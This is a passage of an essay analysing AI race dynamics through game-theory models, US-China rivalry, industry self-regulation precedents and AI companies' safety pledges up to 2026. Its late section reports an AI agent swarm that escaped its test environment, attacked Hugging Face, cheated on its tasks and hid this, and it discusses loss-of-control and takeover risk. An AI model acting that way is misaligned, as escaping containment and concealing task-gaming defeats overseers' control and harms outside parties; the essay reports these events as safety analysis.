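With a cost of 5, the bracket equals 7. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, removing the temptation to accelerate requires the baseline to yield only about 0.8 more per round than accelerating. If the chance is 50%, the baseline must yield 7 more. Restraint is therefore easier when AGI seems far away, provided the slower pace yields more in the meantime.

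But the slower pace may well earn less, because a country whose developers release better models sooner can sell more of them. If a country that accelerates alone earns 1 more per round, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, the countries will accelerate even at a cost of 20. Ordinary revenue can therefore restart a race that fear of catastrophe would have stopped, so profit matters even in a game between states.

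If countries can react to each other, each can also deter the other from accelerating by threatening to accelerate permanently if the other does so even once. When AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, this threat works if both countries can detect cheating and both earn more from the baseline than from accelerating together in the period before AGI arrives.

### How dangerous does AI have to be?

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how likely a catastrophe has to be before the game changes. Two states each decide whether to build superintelligence. Holding back means not building it at all, whereas RAND's cautious country keeps building, but more slowly. If neither state builds, both get 0. Otherwise the winner gains $W$ and the loser loses $W$, unless the winner loses control of its AI, which happens with probability $q$. In that case both states lose $D$.

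A state whose rival holds back gets 0 if it also holds back, and $(1-q)W - qD$ if it builds. It therefore prefers to hold back when

$$q > \frac{W}{W+D}$$

The threshold is 50% if a catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. If its rival builds, a state always does better to build too, because the danger exists anyway and joining turns certain defeat into an even chance of winning. The game is a prisoner's dilemma below the threshold and a stag hunt above it.

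The cost of losing the race does not appear in the formula. A state that dreads Chinese domination has no extra reason to build if it knows that China is holding back. Its dread matters only when it is unsure. From the same payoffs, a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival will do so with a probability of at least

$$\frac{(1-q)W}{qD}$$

When the risk of catastrophe is just above the threshold, restraint is possible but requires almost complete trust. With $D$ at nine times $W$, a state that puts the risk at 11% needs to be 90% confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. The confidence it needs falls to 44% at a 20% risk and 11% at a 50% risk. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, the confidence it needs at a 20% risk rises from 44% to 62%.

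According to the essay, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of doom at 10% or more. But in a game between states, governments' estimates matter, and the two governments may disagree. If one thinks the risk is 2%, it will build regardless of what the other does. The other may think the risk is 20%, but once it expects its rival to build, it will build too.

### Does racing itself raise the risk?

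The threshold calculation uses the same $q$ whether one state builds or both do, but a state that builds alone can take its time, so its risk is probably lower. Suppose a catastrophe is nine times as bad as victory is good, and its chance is 5% with one builder and 12% in a race. A state whose rival holds back faces the 5% risk, which is below the 10% threshold, so each state builds. The game is a prisoner's dilemma even though the states end up facing a 12% risk. Comparing only the risk of an all-out race with the threshold could therefore misidentify the game.

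If the race instead raises the risk to 30%, the states are playing a third kind of game, chicken. Each would like to build alone but would rather lose than race, so each has an incentive to convince the other that it will never back down. The lead Aschenbrenner wants, which would allow more careful work, would also make building alone more attractive.

The essay assumes that nothing happens if both states hold back, but a commenter points out that superintelligence might let people live far longer. A leader who cares about that will value winning more, which raises the threshold. If losing is also less bad than winning is good, perhaps because the loser gets the new medicines too, both states can prefer a race to mutual restraint when the risk is low enough. They would then have no collective-action problem, although citizens who bear the risk might disagree with their leaders.

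### The trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also concludes that states are in a stag hunt, which it calls a trust dilemma, but it starts from two premises held by people who want to race. The first is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, and the second is that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. The paper argues that if both premises are true, racing is extremely dangerous for the state that does it.

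If rivals know that superintelligence could defeat their nuclear deterrents, they have reason to attack a project to build it before it is finished. An AI powerful enough to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a deadly threat to its builder if it escaped control. It would have to improve very quickly, or other countries could keep up, and control is hardest during rapid improvement. Even if the state kept control, the few people in charge of the AI would gain enormous power over everyone else in the country.

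In one example, the United States is close to building superintelligence and thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds. It sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. If it came to think that the chance of China building was below 10%, it would hold back. Information about China could therefore change its decision without changing its goals.

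Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification does not have to be perfect, because each side gains so much from mutual restraint. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both states cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one cooperates, the printed table gives it 2 and the defector 0, which would make cooperation the better choice in every case, but their description implies that these two numbers should be swapped. With that correction, a state should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This threshold depends on the payoffs they chose. With the essay's payoffs and a risk just over 10%, it is close to 100%.

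Their argument is strong against anyone who accepts both premises, but many officials do not. A government that expects AI to improve its economy and, somewhat, its weapons is not pursuing a decisive advantage, and it may see little risk in going faster. Katzke and Futerman think states can compete for a general technological lead without racing to superintelligence. This will be hard in practice because the same models and chips serve both purposes. Concentrated power also mainly endangers citizens, and leaders who expect to control the AI themselves might find it attractive.

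### Are the United States and China racing?

American officials talk about a race. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, and the government put "Winning the Race" in the title of its 2025 AI Action Plan. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

The government's actions fit a race to superintelligence less well. It has repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it does not consistently act as if it were racing. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, several of Trump's officials and advisers rejected the idea that AGI was near. David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, defined winning as a world that runs on American technology instead of China's. Selling chips to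 China can serve that aim. The Biden administration came closer to racing for AGI, since it restricted chip exports partly because it feared that the first country to reach AGI would keep its lead forever.

The US government has also spent little on AI compared with the companies. Transformer puts the Pentagon's 2024 budget request for AI at $1.8 billion. Anthropic alone spent more than five times that on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

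China's official plans are mostly about using AI across the economy. Transformer reports that the AI+ Initiative, the most comprehensive statement of the country's AI strategy, never mentions AGI or superintelligence. In the five-year plan of March 2026, the government promises only to "explore development paths" for general AI. China's main economic planning body compares AI to the steam engine and electricity. The government also has not gathered the country's computing power into one project, as it probably would if it were racing to build AGI.

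Chinese companies also spend far less than American ones. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. But low spending is ambiguous evidence about what China wants. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that it would make little sense for Chinese developers to bet everything on computing power, because they have fewer advanced chips and less capital. If that is the main reason, they could change strategy if they got more chips.

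Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, argues that the race between the United States and China began as a fiction and in important ways still is one. The title of one of his articles, *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, sums up his view. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him as saying that people in the West use the story to justify progress at all costs, and that many of those who promote it stand to benefit. The Transformer article is not independent support for this, because it draws on a paper that the article's author wrote with Ó hÉigeartaigh.

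Others see more of a race. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the superpowers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, agrees that China is ahead in spreading AI through society but warns against concluding that the country has lost interest in AGI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* also cites the Bank of China's plan to invest 1 trillion yuan (about $140 billion) and a Reuters report that China had told its AI leaders to avoid travel to the United States.

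Chinese developers have become more ambitious. In *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), the blogger jacquesthibs reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist considers self-improving AI an obvious idea. Chinese companies now seem to the blogger to take AGI seriously, but not yet superintelligence.

The Chinese state has also started to discuss the danger openly. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that policymakers were already preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers warned about in September. China's latest safety framework warns that AI development may start to accelerate itself (Thorbecke, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, 2026). In mid-November, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay on the dangers of an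 "intelligence explosion", in which AI's goals might diverge from what people intended and humanity might not survive. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers the essay the strongest warning about existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

The *Qiushi* essay makes a stag hunt more plausible, because restraint depends on both governments believing that the danger is serious. But jacquesthibs points out that the essay does not call for slowing down, and that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, not a change of policy. A government that agreed with Aschenbrenner could also publish such a warning and race anyway. The evidence so far better supports Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, that Beijing is not running a crash programme for superintelligence, than the idea that the rivalry is fictional. Even without such a programme,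 countries that compete over exports, weapons and growth can refuse safety rules for fear of falling behind.

### Do companies create the rivalry?

In a stag hunt, a state's best choice can depend on what it believes its rival will do. In the earlier case, a state that sees a 20% risk of catastrophe should hold back only if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If American officials are 60% confident that China will hold back, they should do the same. If lobbyists lower that confidence to 30%, the officials should build, even though nothing in China has changed. Chinese officials who see them build would then have good reason to build too.

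Companies have often used China as an argument against regulation:

- **Facial recognition.** In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that limits on such technology would make American companies fall behind Chinese ones.
- **Safety testing.** In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website claiming that SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before release, would "let China take the lead on AI."
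- **Copyright.** In its comments on the 2025 AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright limits on training data.

These examples come from Transformer. The copyright example is particularly telling, because looser copyright rules would save OpenAI money whether or not China was racing. Transformer also repeats a New Yorker report that in 2017 Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to compete. One official later concluded that this was just a sales pitch.

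The argument works partly because politicians of both parties accept it. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a Senate hearing at which the Republican Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell both said they wanted to beat China, and Altman asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down." In *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the research group AI Now calls the idea of an arms race a critical asset for American AI companies because it wins them government support. Chatham House, a London think tank, notes that people often invoke the race to dismiss calls for a slowdown.

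But lobbying does not fully explain the rivalry. American alarm became serious in 2017, when China's government published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030. Defence officials had their own reasons to worry about a military competitor, and in 2019 the defence secretary was urging technology companies to work with the Pentagon. The industry also disagrees about what the rivalry requires. Anthropic has called for tighter limits on chip exports to China, while Nvidia, which makes the chips, says that America wins by selling them. The Biden administration restricted exports anyway, and chipmakers lost sales.

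People can also make the argument sincerely. Altman and Amodei have both said that a democratic world depends on democracies developing AGI before authoritarian states do, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) report in *Against racing to AGI*. They profit from this belief, which is a reason to check it carefully but does not make it false.

The events of September 2026 are better evidence because several companies' leaders and the president disagreed about slowing down. Amodei called for slowing the growth of AI capabilities, and Altman and Musk publicly supported a slowdown (笛苇, 2026, *“拔掉插头也没用”，AI吓跑工程师*). If the government's interest in a race had come only from these companies, it should have weakened when they changed their message. Instead, Trump played down their calls and insisted that the United States was leading China and would stay ahead. But other companies still favoured speed,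 and years of lobbying may have shaped what officials believe.

Without private investors, the US government would face much less lobbying for a race and lose nearly all of the money that pays for one. It would have to fund the work itself, as the commission proposed in 2024, and neither it nor the Chinese government has yet done so on a scale close to the companies'. A race between governments alone would therefore probably start more slowly than today's. It could still speed up quickly if either government became convinced that the other was close to superintelligence, and even a false belief could have this effect, as the Soviet biological weapons programme shows.

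## When can rivals hold back without being forced to?

Most of the race models described so far let each competitor choose its pace only once, but real companies watch one another and can change speed at any time. A company that slows down can speed up again if its rivals don't follow, and if one rival pulls ahead, the others can speed up too. Companies that fear the same disaster might therefore restrain each other without government help.

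### Two companies and a moving safety line

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two companies that care only about profit would hold back without being forced to. In their model, each company chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). Its capability is its total progress so far. Safety knowledge advances by itself at a constant speed $g$, which is less than 1.

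There is no risk of disaster while the more capable company stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. If it goes above that level, both companies risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Pausing doesn't remove the risk immediately, because the existing models stay dangerous until safety knowledge catches up.

Before any disaster, company $i$ earns profit at the rate

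$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}$$

where $A_i$ is its own capability and $A_j$ is its rival's. The number $\alpha$ measures how much a company's own progress raises its profit, and $\beta$ measures how much its rival's progress lowers it. Fudenberg and Koh assume that $\alpha$ is larger, so both companies earn more when they advance together.

The comparison is between two strategies, racing and pacing. A racing company always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a company that is behind races to catch up, while the leader picks a point at which to stop and wait. Once the companies are level, they race up to the safety line and then move along it at speed $g$. If they are slightly above the line, they pause until safety knowledge catches up. If they are far above it, they race, because waiting would take too long to be worthwhile.

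### How dangerous must racing be?

Suppose both companies are exactly on the safety line, with $g$ at 0.5, $\alpha$ at 0.10 and $\beta$ at 0.06. If both race, each company's profit grows by about 4% a year, with a chance of losing everything, compared with 2% a year and no danger if both pace.

If the risk of disaster above the line is a constant $\lambda$ per year and the companies discount future profits at rate $r$, each dollar of current yearly profit is worth

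$$\frac{1}{r-(\alpha-\beta)+\lambda} \quad \text{if both race, and} \quad \frac{1}{r-g(\alpha-\beta)} \quad \text{if both pace.}$$

Pacing is worth at least as much as racing when

$$\lambda \geq (1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$$

which is 2% a year in this example. When the danger grows as the companies get further ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh replace $\lambda$ with an "effective hazard", the constant risk that would make racing worth the same amount.

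Below 2%, the companies have no collective-action problem, because each earns more when both race than when both pace. A promise to slow down might help the public, but it would not help the companies, which don't take the public's losses into account.

Above 2%, both companies prefer pacing. In a prisoner's dilemma, both sides would prefer mutual restraint and still race, but here each company sees the other's progress immediately. A company that breaks away cannot build a lead before its rival responds, so it gets only the value of a race between the two of them, which is worth less than pacing. Pacing is therefore an equilibrium whenever both companies prefer it.

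However, racing can also be an equilibrium at the same level of risk. Suppose a company is slightly ahead of a rival that will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down to stay on the safety line, it avoids the danger only until the rival overtakes it, and it gives up profit at a rate of $(1-g)\alpha$, or 5% a year. Slowing down is worthwhile only if the risk is above 5%.

| Yearly risk of disaster above the safety line | Is always racing an equilibrium? | Is pacing an equilibrium? |
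|---|---|---|
| Below 2% | Yes | No |
| 2% to 5% | Yes | Yes |
| Above 5% | No | Yes |

In the middle row, the companies are in something like a stag hunt, and what they do depends on what they expect of each other. The leader may refuse to slow down alone even if it would lose very little by doing so. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, it would lose about 1.5% of its value.

Faster safety research makes restraint easier in this model. If $g$ rises to 0.75, the two thresholds fall by half, to 1% and 2.5%, because companies that keep to the safety line give up less growth. In Gan's model, by contrast, better safety research led racing developers to go faster. But those developers chose their research shares once and could not reward each other for slowing down.

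### Would AI companies pass the test?

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts, who on average gave a 21.5% chance that AI with dangerous capabilities would cause a catastrophe within the next five years if companies and governments added no new safeguards. That equals a constant risk of about 4.8% a year, near the top of the middle row. But the experts' definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which need not put any AI developer out of business. The risk that matters to the companies in the model is therefore smaller.

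The thresholds also depend on growth rates far too low for today's AI industry. If racing doubled both companies' profits every year, the lower threshold would be about 35% a year instead of 2%. Fudenberg and Koh assume that growth continues forever and need discounting to outpace it, so at that growth rate the model would apply only if the companies valued a dollar of profit a year away at less than 50 cents today. Fast growth makes voluntary restraint much harder to sustain, and the model doesn't fit a short boom well.

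Whether rivals pause also depends on how far behind safety knowledge is at the start. With the original growth rates, a 10% discount rate and a 3% risk, the formulas imply that two evenly matched companies would pause only if safety knowledge could catch up within about 2.6 years. At a 6% risk, they would wait up to 6.9 years. Many people who want a slowdown think safety research is already far behind, and this kind of cooperation is most likely to fail when the gap is large.

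### Secret progress and other complications

AI companies develop and use models internally before releasing them, so Fudenberg and Koh assume that each company sees its rival's progress only after a delay of $L$ years. A company that secretly races builds a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival can respond, and the rival may never close it.

With the same numbers and a 10% discount rate, pacing breaks down if the delay is longer than about five months at a 2.1% risk, or 4.8 years at 3%. At 5% or more, pacing can survive any delay. Secrecy therefore does the most damage when the companies only just prefer pacing. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, the five months would shrink to about two weeks. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator track their internal progress, such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models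 for dangerous abilities.

Fudenberg and Koh study only two companies and also assume that they agree about how large the danger is. In practice, as with governments, a company that sees little risk may race whatever the others do, and a larger field is more likely to contain such a company. If each company has an independent 20% chance of thinking the risk is below the threshold, two companies will both want to hold back 64% of the time, but five will all want to only 33% of the time.

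Harm to outsiders doesn't affect the companies' choices in the model either. Fudenberg and Koh point out that pacing would be easier to sustain if the companies counted some of society's losses. Cooperation between companies that ignore those losses may not be safe. For some parameter values, they earn even more by taking turns running ahead of the safety line than by pacing, and running ahead exposes everyone else to the danger.

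Finally, nobody in the model pays for safety research. It advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, so the result concerns how fast they develop AI and does not show that they would fund enough safety work.

### What makes cooperation easier

Askell and colleagues look at cooperation more generally. In their game, a company expects its rival to hold back with probability $p$. Holding back pays $a$ if the rival also holds back and $b$ if it races. Racing pays $c$ if the rival holds back and $d$ if both race. The company should hold back when

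$$pa+(1-p)b > pc+(1-p)d$$

Each of the five quantities corresponds to a condition that helps:

- High trust means that companies expect each other to hold back ($p$ is high).
- Shared upside means that they gain a lot from holding back together ($a$ is high).
- Low exposure means that a company loses little if it holds back alone ($b$ is not too low).
- Low advantage means that a company gains little by racing alone ($c$ is low).
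- Shared downside means that an all-out race is bad for everyone in it ($d$ is low).

A company needs less trust in its rival if it would lose less by holding back alone. In the stag hunt described earlier, a company should hold back if it is more than 50% confident that its rival will. If the payoff from holding back alone were 0.5 instead of 0, that threshold would fall to about 33%.

Fudenberg and Koh's companies meet two of these conditions. They see each other's progress quickly, so racing alone brings little advantage, and a disaster would hurt them all. Askell and colleagues add that repeated dealings generally help, because companies can build trust and punish those who break it. But they warn that very rapid progress could leave time for only one round. A company may also break an agreement without meaning to, since it is often unclear how much safety work is enough.

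### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On March 28, 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A presidential commission recommended strict government standards but also told the industry to set and police its own. In December, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to do so.

In *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees draws on well over 100 interviews to describe the surprising success that followed. Rees portrays safety practices before the accident as appalling and INPO as a powerful force for change. The title refers to how an accident at the worst plant could turn the public and the government against every operator, which gave careful operators a selfish reason to improve careless ones.

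The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) gave nuclear companies a way to check one another's plants. It inspected each of the country's 66 nuclear sites every two years, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied INPO as a possible model for oil companies. A team of about 20 people spent two weeks at the site and several more weeks preparing and reviewing its findings. Many of the inspectors worked at other companies' plants, so they knew where to look and took good ideas back to their own plants.

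Once a year, INPO's president gathered the chief executives of all 26 operators in a private room and revealed every site's grade, from 1 (the best) to 5. An executive whose plant got a 4 had to explain it on the spot. A 5 meant a shutdown, but no plant had received a 5 since the late 1980s.

INPO also had the backing of a government agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and can close them. INPO met with the NRC four times a year and reported plants with serious problems. According to King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and in one of those cases the NRC ordered a shutdown.

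Insurance gave the operators another reason to watch each other. Devanney, who writes a blog on nuclear power, argues that the Price-Anderson Act, the law on paying for nuclear accidents, in effect made all American plants insure one another. He adds that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance.

If 26 operators split the cost of a $13 billion accident equally, each would pay $500 million, even if its own plants were perfect. That gives them a strong reason to inspect each other's plants. But sharing also cuts the cost to the careless operator from $13 billion to $500 million, so without inspections, mutual insurance could make plants less safe.

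It is hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused, because Rees's book studies one industry and has no comparison group of plants outside INPO. The Nation's *After Three Mile Island* points out that government rules also multiplied after the accident and enforcement became stricter. Some critics doubted that oversight had improved much. The Project on Government Oversight's *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) found that the NRC had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years.

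### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

The chemical industry had a similar reason to act. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990, and most people did not distinguish between chemical companies. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association created Responsible Care and required every member to join.

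The programme had six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but none of them limited how much pollution a plant could emit. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to check. The association could expel members, but by the time King and Lenox studied it, it had never expelled one for breaking the codes. A board member described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The leniency was partly due to antitrust law, which often limits how far competitors can punish each other for breaking a joint agreement.

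To test whether the programme worked, King and Lenox collected government data on toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. They weighted the chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each plant's emissions with what they would expect from a plant of its size in the same part of the industry.

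Companies that polluted heavily for their sector were more likely to be members of the programme. Members also improved more slowly than non-members, relative to similar plants. The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but after 1990 non-members improved faster than before while members continued at roughly their old rate. King and Lenox suggest that membership may have been a smokescreen, because a company could point to the programme when critics complained about its pollution.

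The evidence that Responsible Care made its members worse is weak. When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap between members and nonmembers was no longer statistically significant. That test relied only on companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. Members may also have looked worse because they reported their emissions more honestly.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to account for the fact that companies choose whether to join a self-regulation program by using facts about a company's other plants to predict its membership. For example, local pressure on a plant in New Jersey might lead the company to join but would not directly change what its plant in Louisiana emits. Across 2,735 plants between 1988 and 2001, they found that joining did not reduce pollution relative to the size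 of the plant. In several versions of the analysis, joining raised toxic air pollution by 7% to 9%, which is more than the industry's average yearly improvement.

Both industries wanted to protect a shared reputation, but a chemical company could do that without polluting less. Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that people see as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking self-control. Such an industry benefits from looking safer whether or not it is. Nuclear operators would have found it harder to look safe without being safe, because a meltdown is difficult to hide.

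### Did the regulator make the difference?

King and Lenox think INPO may have succeeded because the NRC, which Rees called a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", could punish operators who cheated. They propose that self-regulation needs penalties from well-informed outsiders.

Yet the chemical industry had a regulator too. The Environmental Protection Agency collected the emissions data that King and Lenox used, and chemical companies had to obey pollution laws. Responsible Care's own codes, however, had no connection to the government's power. No inspector checked whether members followed the codes, and nobody passed a bad report to an agency that could close the plant.

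The industries differed in other ways that could explain the result. INPO had 26 operators to watch, while the chemical association had about 180 members. Nuclear operators paid for each other's accidents. They also faced less competition, because the government regulated the electricity market. An operator that shut down a reactor for repairs lost money, but it did not have to worry about permanently losing customers to a rival. INPO's success is therefore better evidence that companies can solve a problem of shared reputation than that they can stop a race. The NRC (1996) told INPO's chief executives that deregulation and competition were testing both organisations.

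When political opposition blocked government rules on toxic coal ash, power companies managed it under a voluntary plan. In 2008 a dam at a coal plant in Tennessee gave way and spilled more than a billion gallons of ash and water. The plant's owner, the Tennessee Valley Authority, also ran nuclear reactors, which the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversaw. The federal government owns the Authority, so shareholder pressure cannot explain why its reactors had stricter oversight than its coal ash.

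The Deepwater Horizon commission pairs this case with a voluntary programme from 2004 that let large investment banks assess their own risks. The head of the Securities and Exchange Commission ended it during the 2008 financial crisis and called it "fundamentally flawed". Because the commission chose both cases as warnings, they do not show how often voluntary schemes fail, but they fit the idea that industries police themselves badly when the government steps back.

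Some people instead see INPO as evidence that private oversight could replace the NRC. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety*, written soon after INPO began, proposed abolishing the NRC and repealing the Price-Anderson Act. Insurers would then enforce safety standards through a body like INPO, because they would pay for accidents. Devanney also regards INPO's inspectors as far more competent than the NRC's. An insurer can be as strict as a regulator if companies need its approval to operate. But a company that can go uninsured can ignore the insurer, so the scheme still depends on a law requiring insurance.

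Frontier developers resemble nuclear operators in that there are only a few of them and a disaster at one would damage the reputation of all. But unlike the operators, they compete for the same customers and do not insure one another, and American developers need no licence that a regulator could take away.

Mark, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that developers pay for a body modelled on FINRA, which polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. The body could require experts to try to make a model misbehave before its release. Each developer would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a government agency. Industry money would let the body pay staff as much as the developers do, which governments usually cannot. The developers would contribute the expertise, but the body's rules would be binding, and the government agency would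 need the power to enforce them against a developer that refused to comply.

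## What have AI companies' own promises achieved?

Frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a licence, so how careful they are depends largely on what they have promised and whether they keep those promises. A company can break a promise outright, word it so loosely that keeping it takes no effort, or rewrite it once it becomes a burden. Since 2023, the last two have been more common than open breaches.

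### The pledges of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023, seven American companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, told the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities before release and let outside experts do some of the testing. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries went further, promising to publish the level of risk they considered intolerable and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company chose its own level and judged for itself whether its models had reached it.

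Some companies had already written safety frameworks, which list the model abilities that would trigger extra precautions. In September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. That December, OpenAI promised not to deploy a model that still posed a high risk after safeguards, and to stop developing one that still posed a critical risk.

Some early promises went badly, most clearly OpenAI's pledge to devote 20% of its computing power to controlling superintelligent AI. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team that was supposed to use that computing power, and people familiar with the team told Fortune that it had never received anything close to 20%. But an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach, because OpenAI had four years to deliver and less than one had passed.

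Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, weeks before it published any report on the model's safety tests. Sixty British politicians later accused the company of breaking its Seoul pledge. Google said it was keeping its commitments, and it had labelled the first version experimental.

### Promises that depend on what rivals do

OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 and added a clause that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that the danger has changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. Its safeguards must also stay stricter than the other developer's. Nobody outside the company has to agree with these judgments.

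The clause makes sense for some dangers. If a rival's model will explain how to make a biological weapon, a criminal can use that model, so OpenAI's refusal to explain it protects people less than before. The argument is much weaker for loss of control, because a second model that might escape from its developer adds to the danger, however careless the first developer was.

If every company adopted a clause like OpenAI's, which permits weaker safeguards when a rival is careless, the least careful company could weaken everyone's safeguards. Anthropic had allowed itself something similar since October 2024. Conditional promises can also help, since in a stag hunt each side needs to hear that the other will hold back if it does. But OpenAI's clause does not commit it to anything extra when rivals are careful.

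In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own. Its new policy separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping would not help anyone if competitors carried on. Anthropic argued that if only careful developers paused, the least careful would set the pace, and those who paused would lose the ability to do safety research on the most capable models. In place of the pause, it promised regular public reports on the risks of its models. It also said it would delay development if it believed both that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

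Critics replied that a commitment to pause unilaterally is needed only when rivals refuse to pause, so dropping it in that case removes the whole commitment. On November 18, 2026, the Center for AI Safety organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision, The Next Web reported in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026). The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. By November 24, the statement had more than 1,000 signatories, according to the centre's newsletter.

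The number of signatories is less informative than it looks, because they ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. They can agree that Anthropic's conduct doesn't match its warnings but disagree about which should change.

Kaplan's claim that stopping would not help anyone is too strong, at least if Gan's model is roughly right. In that model, if one developer holds back, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, but that developer loses nearly all of its chance of winning. So the model supports a less flattering version of Anthropic's argument, in which pausing alone would help other people but ruin the company's position.

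### The calls for a slowdown in September 2026

Companies had been moving towards a joint slowdown since the summer. In June, OpenAI followed Anthropic in calling for an international body that could slow frontier development if necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. In July, researchers at the leading companies asked for government support to develop tools for pacing automated AI research, according to Fortune (2026).

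They were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over the work of building their successors and each generation arrives faster than the last. On September 6, OpenAI said that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked. The same day, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in an essay that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed "for much longer". He hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that OpenAI had released its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, three days before the essay. The release did not strictly contradict the essay, because "for much longer" did not rule out scaling in the short term.

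During the summer, a swarm of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of its closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Martin, the agents organised themselves to cheat on their tasks and hid what they were doing. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed less severe incidents. In early September, the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, echoed the warning.

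Anthropic's chief executive then published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), the essay that gave the movement its name. Amodei offers two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mostly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The second is that the Hugging Face attack did little damage only because the agents were not very capable. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet by hijacking computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

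Amodei also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive people or act by themselves in any coherent way, so researchers would have had little to study during the extra time. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so he thinks one or two more years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger.

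The essay proposes three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
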